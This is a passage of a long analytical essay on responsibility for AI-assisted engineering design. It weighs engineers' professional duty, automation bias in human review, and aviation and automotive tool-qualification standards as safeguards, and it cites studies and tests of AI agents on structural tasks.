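For its August 2026 report, the ACEC Research Institute interviewed 21 people from six groups: engineering firms, public infrastructure owners, technology vendors, AI consultants, insurers and lawyers, and licensing authorities. All six groups agreed that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. Lawyers and insurers said that liability comes from failing to review the AI's work properly, not from the AI's errors themselves. One public owner did not care whether a firm used AI, as long as the firm's answer was correct.

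The institute chose its participants for their experience and says that their agreement does not measure opinion across the profession. Each group also has a reason to agree, since vendors want liability to fall on someone else, engineers want the licence to remain valuable, and clients want someone to hold to account. The interviews are good evidence that these groups accept the duty, but they can't show how carefully engineers carry it out.

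The institute itself predicts that as AI improves, obvious errors will give way to subtle ones, in work that looks reasonable and persuades the reader. This poses a difficulty for the view, because the duty to catch errors would become harder to fulfil as the tools get better, though there should also be fewer errors to catch.

*Calculation models*, from the Institution of Structural Engineers, a British professional body, gives more practical advice. It tells engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. They should ask it for one thing at a time rather than the design of a whole element. For example, they should ask for the formula for a beam's moment resistance, with the clause number, and then confirm that the equation is in the code. The model should explain the process, and a human should do the calculations.

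The Institution supports its warning about arithmetic with an answer ChatGPT gave about itself in June 2025, which is weak evidence and now old. STRUCTURE magazine published a better test, in which the engineering academics Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan gave GPT-5 three independent attempts at each of five structures whose internal forces cannot be found from equilibrium alone. The model wrote and ran its own code and was often wrong, sometimes on a problem it had solved correctly in another attempt. GPT-5 is also old by now, though, and Dowell and Shajihan deliberately gave it no guidance as it worked.

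The advice to go one step at a time would be worth following even if the AI's arithmetic were perfect, because an engineer who has to ask separately about bending, shear and buckling has to know that each needs checking. An engineer who just asks "is this beam compliant?" relies on the AI to select the checks as well as do the calculations.

The Institution of Structural Engineers is firmer about checking. It strongly discourages using language models to check designs without human review, and holds that they cannot currently serve as independent checkers. Once an engineer issues work for review, a competent chartered or licensed human must check it and accept responsibility. For the more demanding categories of check in the UK's standard for roads and bridges, the designer must record which model the design team used, and the checker should avoid any tool built on the same model. Many firms'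 in-house assistants are built on the same few commercial models, so two differently branded tools could both omit a buckling check.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* also warns that giving AI the tasks that graduates used to do may deskill them, and suggests keeping such tools from the most junior staff until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. This matters because the view relies on a signing engineer who would notice a missing check, and people mostly learn to do that by carrying out the checks themselves.

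### When the AI drafts the whole design

The hardest problem for this view is the profession's own definition of the duty. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to be actively involved from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not meet this requirement.

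Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent for the complete steel frame of an office building, and it returns the column layout, beam sizes, connections and drawings. The engineer spends three days checking every member, then seals the drawings. This would comply with a vendor's instruction to review outputs before relying on them. But the definition, read literally, rules it out, however good the checking was. Anyone who offers the engineer's duty as the safeguard therefore has to accept that it forbids something many vendors' wording permits.

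The board has ruled on a similar case involving only humans. In NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, Case 20-2, a public agency's staff decided how to repair a set of underground utility lines and had a consulting firm draw up the plans. The agency then asked the firm's engineer, who had reviewed the drawings, to seal them. The board held that this would be unethical because the engineer had made none of the design decisions, and it likened the practice to "plan-stamping". The engineer's position would look much the same if an AI had replaced the agency's staff. The engineer of the office building has the advantage of the whole project file, whereas the consultant had never received the data on the pipes' condition and so could not verify the repairs. The disadvantage is that an AI has no licence, while the agency had engineers of its own who could properly seal the drawings.

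Defenders of the view reply that directing an AI can be like directing a junior engineer. Nobody expects the head of a project to size every beam, and the profession gave up that idea in Case 90-6. NCSEA, the US council of structural engineers' associations, compares AI's mistakes to those of interns and junior engineers. In Case 24-2, NSPE made the same comparison and said that good direction requires the engineer to set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it.

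State rules give this reply some support. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show an engineer is in charge, including choosing the method, setting quality controls, talking to the client, reviewing calculations and correcting errors. An engineer could do all of these while working with an AI. If an engineer fixes the column grid and the loads, names the checks to run and rejects the first two layouts, it would be strange to say they took no part in the design.

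Still, these rules were made with people in mind. Until May 2024, North Carolina engineers could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees (Tripp, 2024, *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*). The state's licensing board has since issued *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which call for engineers to oversee work in progress as well as the final product, and to be able to reproduce the output without the AI. That would stop the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM, but not necessarily a tired structural engineer who can do a buckling calculation and skips it.

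An AI also differs from a junior in how fast it works and how much it can produce. A junior might take two weeks over the frame, and during that time a senior engineer can question the half-finished work. An AI may return the finished frame within the hour, so there is no work in progress to oversee unless the engineer splits up the job. A senior engineer can also supervise only so many juniors. The chief engineer in Case 86-2 stopped checking because his firm produced more designs than he could read, and an AI could put an engineer in a two-person office in the same position.

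The standard may also change. The board relaxed it in Case 90-6 because its code has to reflect how engineers generally practise. If most firms come to approve AI-drafted designs after a light review, the board could relax it again for the same reason. The licensing officials whom the ACEC Research Institute interviewed opposed this and insisted on meaningful involvement throughout the work. Building Enclosure reports that the national council of US architects' licensing boards already plans to reassess what "responsible control" requires when architects use AI.

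None of this fully applies to the engineer with the single beam, who chose the steel section, worked out the loads and was involved from the start. That engineer largely meets the definition of responsible charge. The older requirement to check and review in some detail still applies, but an engineer who read the assistant's calculation line by line and found every line correct could honestly claim to have met it. So the view depends on whether qualified people notice what a plausible answer leaves out, which experiments on reviewers can test.

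## The view that warnings fail against predictable reliance

The case against trusting the engineer to notice errors comes mainly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant about a beam, checks the answer by hand and finds it right, then does the same for the next forty beams. The checking has taken many hours and found no errors, and the firm bought the assistant to save time, so the engineer starts to check less. The vendor could have predicted this before selling the product. Critics of disclaimers conclude that a vendor who knows how people will use a tool can't deal with the risk by telling them in writing not to use it that way.

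Nobody in this story is lazy or dishonest, which is why the threat of losing a licence may not change it much.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people working with automated and decision-support systems, and explained the results mostly by attention. Complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures, appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. An engineer finishing the office drawings might have connections to detail, a contractor on the phone and a beam that the assistant has already marked as compliant. The beam gets the least attention because it is the only item that looks finished. The assistant's answer then replaces evidence the engineer would otherwise have gathered, which can lead to both commission and omission errors. The size of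 the effect depends on the person, the situation and the machine, and on how they interact.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The bias also appeared in teams, so adding a second reviewer does not fully solve the problem. An out-of-scope declaration is also an instruction, and the engineer has usually read it months earlier or not at all.

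The review is from 2010, long before engineers had chatbots. Also, an instruction that fails to prevent a bias may still reduce it. Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation, and a professional licence provides that. They also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on an AI system.

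A small experiment suggests that vigilance fades quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect in its work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few cases, the effect is only suggestive. But if watching a tool fail keeps people alert for about one task, a warning on a transparency card is unlikely to keep them alert through a whole set of drawings. Participants who missed a defect were also often very confident, and seeing the previous round's outcome didn't correct this.

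### Why checking less can be reasonable

Skimming may also be a sensible decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on people reviewing AI-written software, argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who intends to be careful. It adds that telling reviewers to take more care "treats attention as a personality trait".

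Checking takes steeply more effort the deeper it goes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how thoroughly to verify the result. Early checks catch the obvious errors with little effort, while deeper ones require recomputing the answer or consulting an expert. Rereading the assistant's arithmetic for the beam takes a minute. To discover that the assistant never considered buckling, the engineer has to work out which checks the beam needs, which is much of the job they were trying to avoid.

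Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows how a better AI could make this worse. In its model, a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate and can either accept it or investigate, at a cost C, to learn the truth. The recruiter's payoff is the probability of deciding correctly, so investigating is worth 1 − C. It makes sense only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter accepts any verdict that seems more than 90 per cent certain, and some of those verdicts are wrong. A more precise AI produces more verdicts above that threshold, so the recruiter investigates less often. The combined accuracy of human and AI can therefore fall as the AI improves, before rising again as the AI approaches perfection. For simplicity, the model assumes that investigating always reveals the truth, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension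 would remain if it only made the recruiter more accurate.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked with an AI that was about 85 per cent accurate and others with one that was about 75 per cent accurate, and all of them knew which they had. Those with the better AI judged applicants less accurately. Those with the worse AI spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. These effects came mainly from the experienced recruiters.

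This evidence comes from hiring, where the recruiters risked only a bonus of up to $20. An engineer has far more to lose, though a penalty is much less likely.

Firms could pay people to stay alert, but this costs more as the tools improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a theoretical result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. If a firm pays reviewers a bonus for each error they catch, and the tool's errors fall from 20 to 5 per 1,000 answers, the bonus must quadruple to make the same checking worthwhile. Wharton adds that "professional norms alone are not enough" to sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. That contradicts the view that the engineer's duty is enough, although a mathematical model of incentives can't show how strong engineers' professional norms are.

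### The competence shadow

An engineer who resists all of this and checks thoroughly may still search in the wrong places. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way gaps in an AI's analysis limit which hazards people think of, which scenarios they examine and which safeguards they keep.

Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. An AI can be good at standards and poor at the last three. An AI assessing a robot that helps elderly people at home might list mechanical failures and collisions but miss how someone with dementia would behave around the robot.

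The model measures quality as the share of all safety issues that the final analysis identifies. Siddique supposes that a human working alone finds 85 per cent and the AI alone finds 65 per cent. If the AI goes first and one human reviews its output, the quality is:

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

The 0.35 is the share of issues that the AI misses, and the bracket is the reviewer's chance of finding one of them, which starts at 0.85. The AI's framing leaves 0.8 of the possible failures in view, and the reviewer spends only 0.3 of the effort looking for new ones. The reviewer keeps 0.7 of the concerns that the AI didn't share, and managers allow 0.6 of the original time. Together these four factors cut the chance to under 9 per cent. The reviewer and the AI then find 68 per cent of the issues between them, which is worse than the reviewer alone. Without the narrowing,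 they would find about 95 per cent.

| Way of working | Issues found | Staff and time assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | One engineer, full time |
| AI first, engineer reviews | 68% | One engineer, 40% less time |
| Engineer analyses, AI formats | 84% | One engineer, full time |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then compare | 88% | Three engineers, full time |
| Engineer first, AI looks for gaps | 90% | One engineer, full time |

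Siddique concludes that the way people use a tool matters more than its capability. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because only the AI-first row includes the cut in time. The 88 per cent figure also comes from only three engineers. Siddique says that time pressure also affects an engineer who goes first, but the formula for that case leaves it out. Applying the same 40 per cent cut lowers the engineer-first result from 90 per cent to about 67 per cent, no better than letting the AI go first. With full time in both cases, the result is 70 per cent when the AI goes first and 90 per cent when the engineer does. On this model, then, an engineer gains a lot from going first, but only if the firm does not cut the time available.

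Siddique also calculates what share of issues the AI must find before reviewing its output is as good as working alone. The paper gives 74 per cent, but its formula yields about 84 per cent. The corrected figure strengthens the argument, because the AI would have to be nearly as good as the human it was supposed to help.

Siddique chose all these values as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The model also assumes that the reviewer keeps every real issue the AI found and the issues the AI missed are no harder for a human to find than the rest. If the AI tends to miss the subtle ones, a review would add even less.

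### Errors in 1,000 approvals

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. An engineering office makes 1,000 approvals with the help of an AI tool.

| Tool's errors | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 5 | 30% | 3.5 on average |
| 5 | None | 5 |

A reviewer who has come to rely on the original tool lets through five times as many errors as a careful one. Neither the tool nor its documentation has changed, so an office that checked only the tool's accuracy would miss the problem. Critics of disclaimers are concerned about this danger.

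The better tool is a difficult case for proponents of this view. Its reviewer is the least attentive of the three, yet only 3.5 errors get through, compared with 10 when the reliant reviewer uses the old tool. Even without review, only 5 would get through. A careful reviewer with the old tool still did better, letting through 2, and the new reviewer would have to catch 60 per cent of errors to match that.

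The table also leaves out engineers who use no AI. Every row is an improvement if unaided engineers let through 15 errors in 1,000, but worse if they let through only 1. The number of errors also depends on how many designs are approved. An office that used the time it saved to approve three times as many designs with the better tool would let through 10.5 errors, slightly more than the reliant reviewer did with the old one.

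A falling catch rate can be the right response to a better tool. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error that is present within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. A reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate checks until the expected benefit of another minute is worth less than the minute itself. As the tool improves, the rate of escaped errors then stays the same until the tool is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. If catching 90 per cent was right for the old tool, catching 60 per cent is right for the new one, and 2 errors get through either way. With κ at five minutes, the value in Lijo's example, checking takes 11.5 minutes per approval with the old tool and 4.6 with the new one.

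In this model, the reviewer who catches only half the old tool's errors behaves as if the tool made 4 errors in 1,000 approvals instead of 20. That reviewer spends about 3.5 minutes on each approval, which saves 134 hours over the 1,000 but lets through eight more errors. Leaving aside the time to repair errors caught in review, this saves time overall only if each escaped error takes less than about 17 hours to fix. A wrong label on a drawing might, but an undersized beam under a finished floor almost certainly won't. The engineer also gets the saved hours immediately, while someone else may have to pay for the beam years later.

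### What the vendor could do instead

A vendor knows roughly how accurate its tool is and advertises the time it saves. Suppose a full hand check takes twenty minutes and the assistant answers in ten seconds. An engineer who checks every answer in full saves no time, so the advertised saving depends on some engineers checking less than the declaration asks. The vendor can foresee this. EU law's category of reasonably foreseeable misuse reflects the same idea. Similar overreliance has occurred in policing, where officers have treated face-recognition matches as grounds for arrest and not just as leads.

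Repeating the warning may not help. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study using finance and medicine as comparisons, suggests that people may stop noticing disclaimers they see constantly. It also suggests that some readers take disclaimers as a sign of transparency or self-awareness and trust the system more.

Machinery designers generally try to remove a hazard first, guard against it if they can't, and warn about whatever remains. A vendor could treat the beam assistant the same way. It could stop the assistant from giving the verdict "compliant" and have it supply formulas and code clauses instead. It could also hide the assistant's answer until the engineer lists the checks the beam needs. That would bring back some of the work the tool was meant to save, and a competitor without the extra step would probably sell better.

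A vendor could also publish the tool's error rate for each task. Lijo tested the effect of such rates on an AI model that reviewed AI-written financial briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how an engineer would respond.

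Bastani and Cachon's work offers some support for specific declarations. Wharton reports that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. "This assistant often omits lateral-torsional buckling" would give an engineer one thing to check on every beam, whereas "Review all outputs" covers everything and so competes with the rest of their work for time. The argument from predictable reliance is therefore much stronger against general warnings than against precise ones.

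### Whether this would condemn all engineering software

Defenders of the engineer's duty can reasonably reply that predictable reliance is not enough to condemn a tool, since that standard would also condemn the pocket calculator. Engineers already rely on structural analysis programs without redoing the matrix algebra. Those programs are nearly always right, and buildings designed with them rarely collapse. Decades ago, NSPE's ethics board worried that engineers would depend too heavily on computer-aided design, but it then allowed its use.

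Critics can answer that engineers have better grounds for relying on those programs. A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input, so its vendor can test it on problems with known solutions and correct a fault for every customer at once. A language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, as GPT-5 did in STRUCTURE magazine's test. With a conventional program, the engineer also usually decides what to check.

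Checking often takes less effort as well. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the effort of checking limits a tool's usefulness more than the frequency of its errors. A tool is worth using when checking its output takes much less effort than producing it, as when it copies a figure out of a document, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision. An engineer can test a large frame analysis in a few minutes by confirming that the support reactions add up to the applied loads and that a typical beam's moment is close to a hand estimate. There is no equally quick test for whether an AI's answer has left something out.

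Users of conventional software are also prone to automation bias. A frame model with the wrong supports can pass a code check even in a perfectly reliable program.

The same reasoning also allows for some uses of AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an imperfect AI can add safety as an advisory or audit layer, because its errors are largely unrelated to lapses in human attention. Suppose an engineer's 1,000 finished designs contain 20 errors, and a tool then catches half of those errors. Ten remain, as long as the engineer doesn't take less care because they expect the tool to check the work. The danger is greatest when people defer uncritically to wrong output, because the human and the AI then fail together.

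Critics of disclaimers can therefore accept a tool that gives a second opinion on finished work, or one whose answers are easy to check. They object to a tool that gives its answer first and relies on a warning to get users to do a laborious check. Engineers should rely on the beam assistant as they do on an analysis program only if someone has tested it as thoroughly, on the same kind of beams.

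## The view that approval should depend on tested tools

Assurance engineers gather evidence that a safety-critical system is fit for use. In aviation and the car industry, they follow rules about how much evidence a software tool needs before anyone may rely on it. The amount depends on the tool's task and on what other checks would catch its mistakes.

Suppose two vendors sell AI assistants for checking beams. One has tested a fixed version of its assistant on 3,000 steel floor beams with known answers and found no errors. The other has only given demonstrations. Both write "not intended for compliance decisions" in their documentation. This exclusion is too strict for the tested assistant, which may well be more reliable on such beams than a tired engineer. It is too weak for the untested one, because vendors' usual exclusions let an engineer use an answer after a quick review, and nobody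 knows how often this assistant is wrong. An assurance engineer would replace both statements with a list of the tasks each tool has passed tests on.

This view allows for imperfect tools. Under DO-178C, the standard that aircraft makers follow to get software certified, tool qualification aims to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. According to Pothon (2013) in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, the committee behind the standard wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than humans at some kinds of analysis.

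### When aviation requires qualification

A software team first asks whether the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires, and whether anyone verifies the tool's output. If someone verifies it, the tool needs no qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from an industry user group, gives the compiler as an example. A compiler could introduce an error when it turns source code into machine code, but the team tests the finished software.

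If nobody verifies the output, the team asks what the tool's mistakes could do. A tool that writes part of the flight software could insert an error, while a tool that only checks the software could miss one. Missing an error is more serious if the team also uses the tool's result to justify dropping another check, because DO-178C relies on several layers of checking, as Pothon explains.

The team then combines the answer with the software's level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, includes the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs):

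| What the tool's mistakes could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also drops another check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, lists what the team must show at each level, from 76 objectives at TQL-1 down to 14 at TQL-5. At TQL-5, the team can treat the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how the developer built it. That makes TQL-5 the most plausible level for a language model, which nobody outside the developer can fully inspect. The next level up, TQL-4, requires a description of every function in the tool and some detail of its architecture, which would be very hard to write for a general-purpose chatbot.

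A vendor can't do all of this alone, because the user has to write down what they need from the tool, then install and test it in their own environment. Neither DO-178C nor DO-330 applies to office buildings, but Pothon notes that DO-330 was also meant for other fields to use once they had defined their own criteria.

### How the car industry grades confidence in a tool

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, reaches a similar result with two judgements. The first is tool impact, rated TI1 if the tool could not introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The second is confidence that something in the process would prevent or detect the tool's error, rated TD1 for high, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less.

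Together these give a tool confidence level (TCL). According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, every TI1 tool is TCL1, while a TI2 tool is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 for error detection of TD1, TD2 or TD3 respectively. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools require qualification.

The names are misleading, because a poor tool can be TCL1 if somebody reliably rechecks everything it does. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* warns customers about vendors who claim to have "achieved" a level, since the level describes how a project uses the tool. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* explains that tools at TCL2 and TCL3 are also acceptable once the team has qualified them. A firm can therefore get the confidence it needs by checking the output or by testing the tool, but ISO 26262 doesn't allow it to skip both and add a disclaimer.

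### An AI reviewer with and without an independent check

Suppose a team has 1,000 requirements for safety-critical software. An AI reads them and flags 60 that look ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The qualification the AI needs depends on what the engineers do next.

| What the team does | DO-178C, level A software | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers review all 1,000 requirements independently of the AI | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |
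| Engineers read only the 60 flagged requirements | TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on how likely later steps are to expose a missed defect |
| Engineers read only the 60 and also cut later tests because the AI found few problems | TQL-4 | Probably TCL3 |
| The AI rewrites the requirements and nobody verifies the new text | TQL-1 | Probably TCL3 |

In the second row, the AI alone reviewed 940 of the requirements. A manager could still honestly describe this as "AI with human review", because a human looked at everything the AI reported. The engineer who reads the beam assistant's bending and shear calculation is in the same position as that reviewer, because the assistant didn't flag the missing buckling check. Under the aviation and car rules, reading only what the AI reports would count as an unverified use of the tool.

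### NVIDIA's classification of its own reviewer

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, slides dated 10 June 2026) describes NVIDIA's AI reviewer for the software requirements of DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles. The reviewer checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down, but it can't edit them. Di Miscio and Saracino divide its work into eight phases, of which five are ordinary deterministic software, two are hybrid and one is mostly language-model analysis. They tune the reviewer to miss as few defects as possible and accept more false alarms in return.

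They rate the tool TI2, because it could mask an error in a safety requirement. They rate error detection TD1, citing safeguards inside the tool, rules in the workflow and later development activities. This gives an expected level of TCL1, so the tool would need no qualification. They add the condition that it "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate.

That condition is an out-of-scope declaration, but here the safety argument depends on it. If engineers stopped reading the requirements themselves, they would remove part of the reason for the TD1 rating, and the tool would need qualification even though its software hadn't changed.

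The TD1 rating looks optimistic. Di Miscio and Saracino justify the AI reviewer partly on the grounds that comparing tens of millions of document pairs by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. If humans can't compare all those pairs, they can't independently catch every contradiction the AI misses. Later testing may catch some, but Di Miscio and Saracino acknowledge in the slides that a missed defect could come to light late and affect safety, and they list automation bias and complacency among the risks. In NVIDIA's defence, if nobody was comparing most of those pairs before, the AI adds a check without replacing one, as long as engineers keep reviewing what they reviewed before.

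### Deciding task by task

A single rating for a whole assistant would be too coarse, because an engineer might use it to draw a connection, look up a clause and judge a beam in the same hour. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a framework published in October, divides a project into small units of work and assigns each to one of five arrangements:

- **A.** The AI produces something, and a deterministic program accepts or rejects it.
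- **B.** A statistical test accepts or rejects the AI's output, using a threshold that the team has calibrated on similar cases with known answers.
- **C.** A named, authorised person decides, with the AI either advising or drafting.
- **D.** An established conventional tool does the work, because an AI would add nothing.
- **E.** AI takes no part.

According to Tan, Arrangement C, which covers an engineer's seal on an AI-assisted design, guarantees only that an authorised person accepted the result. Tan writes, "Human authority does not imply human correctness". Arrangement A guarantees more, but only about the check that somebody wrote. If nobody included buckling, a program that tests bending and shear perfectly will still accept a beam that buckles.

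Tan also works out when such a gate would improve on the process it replaces. Suppose the gate accepts a share P of cases, and the old process has an error rate of h on those cases. Among the accepted outputs, let g be the share that fail the written check and f the share that pass it but break the real requirement. The gain in correct results is then at least P × (h − g − f).

Suppose the gate accepts 80 per cent of beams, and engineers working alone get 2 per cent of those wrong. If g is 0.5 per cent and f is 1 per cent, the gain is at least 0.8 × (2 − 0.5 − 1), or 0.4 percentage points. If the written check leaves out more of the real requirement and f rises to 2 per cent, the formula no longer guarantees a gain. The formula also assumes that rejected beams go to a process as good as the old one. The human error rate has to be measured on the accepted beams, because they may be easier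 than the rest.

Tan tried the framework on a segment of wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, with 17 units of work. An AI wrote the program that generates the shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Conventional software did the structural calculations. Some of the calculated stresses were within their limits, but Tan had not shown that they would stay there if the software divided the part into a finer mesh of small elements. Under rules Tan had fixed in advance, those results went to an engineer instead of passing. A person looking only at the numbers could easily have approved them. This is a single case run by the framework's own author, who does not claim that it shows the spar to be safe or certifiable.

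Any scheme like this has to match what people do as well as what the procedure calls for. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades uses of language models by how much harm an error could do and by autonomy, from "assisted" to "fully automated". If an engineer must confirm an assistant's verdict on a beam, that use would be "guided", the second-lowest level of autonomy. If the engineer confirms every verdict without checking it, the assistant is in practice fully automated, and the firm's risk assessment is wrong.

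### Leaving the calculation to verified tools

Some firms could avoid the hardest part of qualifying a language model by not letting it calculate anything. Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, tested this approach at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine components in Sweden. The language model reads the company's written procedure, inspects the data and writes code to prepare the inputs. Verified engineering tools do the calculations. The engineer supervises, reviews the output and makes the final judgement.

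The task was a strength analysis of a structure at the rear of a jet engine, with new loads from the engine maker. The new data differed from the previous delivery in four ways:

- The file was in a different format.
- The units were imperial instead of metric.
- Some points on the model had the names "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard".
- The engine maker wanted all forces along one axis multiplied by 1.04.

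A conventional script would have failed on the format or the names, and somebody would have noticed. The units and the 1.04 factor are more dangerous because a script could ignore them and produce wrong numbers without an error message.

Two engineers at the company used the system for the first step, preparing the loads. One, who was familiar with AI agents, approved a plan and checked the finished work. The other, who was new to them, asked for one step at a time and inspected each result. Both got the same correct output. The researchers then had an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 do a longer version of the task by itself ten times. A company expert checked the logs and found all ten runs correct. In a separate test, the researchers told the agent to stop if the data did not match the procedure, and it stopped in all ten runs.

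Ten successes out of ten is a good result, but it is much weaker evidence than it sounds. If a tool succeeds with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. At 95 per cent confidence, an engineer can rule out only the values of p that would give such a streak less than a 5 per cent chance.

| Tests in a row without a failure | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74% |
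| 29 | At least 90% |
| 299 | At least 99% |
| 2,995 | At least 99.9% |

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give the figures for 29 and 299 and recommend at least ten runs before deployment, with more for critical tasks. Tan gives the figure for 2,995. The vendor with 3,000 correct beams could therefore claim an error rate below about one in 1,000, if those beams are representative. With one error, it would need about 4,700 beams to make the same claim.

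All ten runs at GKN also used the same data, so they show that the agent handles that delivery consistently, but not how it would handle the next one. Likewise, an engineer who ran one beam through an assistant 299 times would learn a lot about how the assistant handles that beam and very little about how it handles others.

The researchers also noticed themselves becoming too trusting during development. They were more tempted to accept an output after a second AI agent had approved it, and they read the conclusion before examining the work. They suggest planting errors to keep engineers alert, as airports do with baggage screeners, but have not tested this.

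### Variable output, silent updates and unfamiliar inputs

Critics of this view can object that the aviation and car rules developed around tools that behave the same way every time. In another paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software lists "means to ensure the determinism of the tool" among the things that qualification data should cover. A language model's output varies between attempts, as GPT-5's did in STRUCTURE magazine's test, and Otten and colleagues warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the output substantially. An engineer who types "is this beam OK?" might get different checks from one who asks for a full code check.

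Tan responds by proposing a deterministic check after the AI. It then doesn't matter how erratic the AI is, because only outputs that pass the check get through. This works well where checking a result is easier than producing it, as with the shape of a part. It is less useful for the beam, because if a conventional program can carry out the whole code check, the engineer can run that program and doesn't need the AI's opinion. Tan would assign such a task to arrangement D.

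Updates are a more practical problem, because a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and the old test results then no longer apply to the product in use. Siemens calls it a "falsehood" to certify a tool's future versions. The FAA's guidance calls for analysing a change to a qualified tool and, for a checking tool, verifying it again or requalifying it. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues would rerun the tests after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the documents.

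A firm that connects to a model directly can often stay on one version and rerun its tests before moving to a new one. An engineer using the assistant built into a design program may not have that option. The vendor could still state which version it tested, on which tasks and when, so that the engineer could see whether the results still applied.

Even a fixed model can receive inputs unlike those in its tests. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that machine-learning systems do worse when conditions differ from their training data, and that methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs are never perfect. Its examples are mostly components inside products, such as a car's vision system, but the same problem could arise if a design assistant tested on floor beams were given a crane beam.

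Assurance engineers reply that the task should have strict bounds. A vendor could limit the assistant to steel floor beams between 3 and 12 metres long, under uniform load, with a concrete slab fixed to the top flange. Ordinary code could then refuse everything else. This is a limit on inputs, like those in the first model cards. The code can check lengths and loads because they are numbers in the building model, but it would wrongly accept a beam if the model shows a slab that the builders haven't poured yet.

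Fixed versions do least to answer the objection that a repeatable result can be wrong every time. An assistant that always omits buckling is consistent, and it would score 100 per cent on 3,000 beams if the people who wrote the answer key also considered only bending and shear. Tan therefore separates whether a tool computes what it should from whether the engineering model suits the question. Qualification covers only the first, because the second depends on supports, loads and simplifications that somebody chose before the calculation began.

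### How well current models do engineering tasks

*MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on those choices. The researchers gave an AI agent short descriptions of 50 objects, such as "a park bench". The agent had to produce a shape, decide how people use the object, choose supports, loads and materials, and run a structural analysis. With Claude Opus 5.5, this took an average of 6.5 minutes and $1.30 per object.

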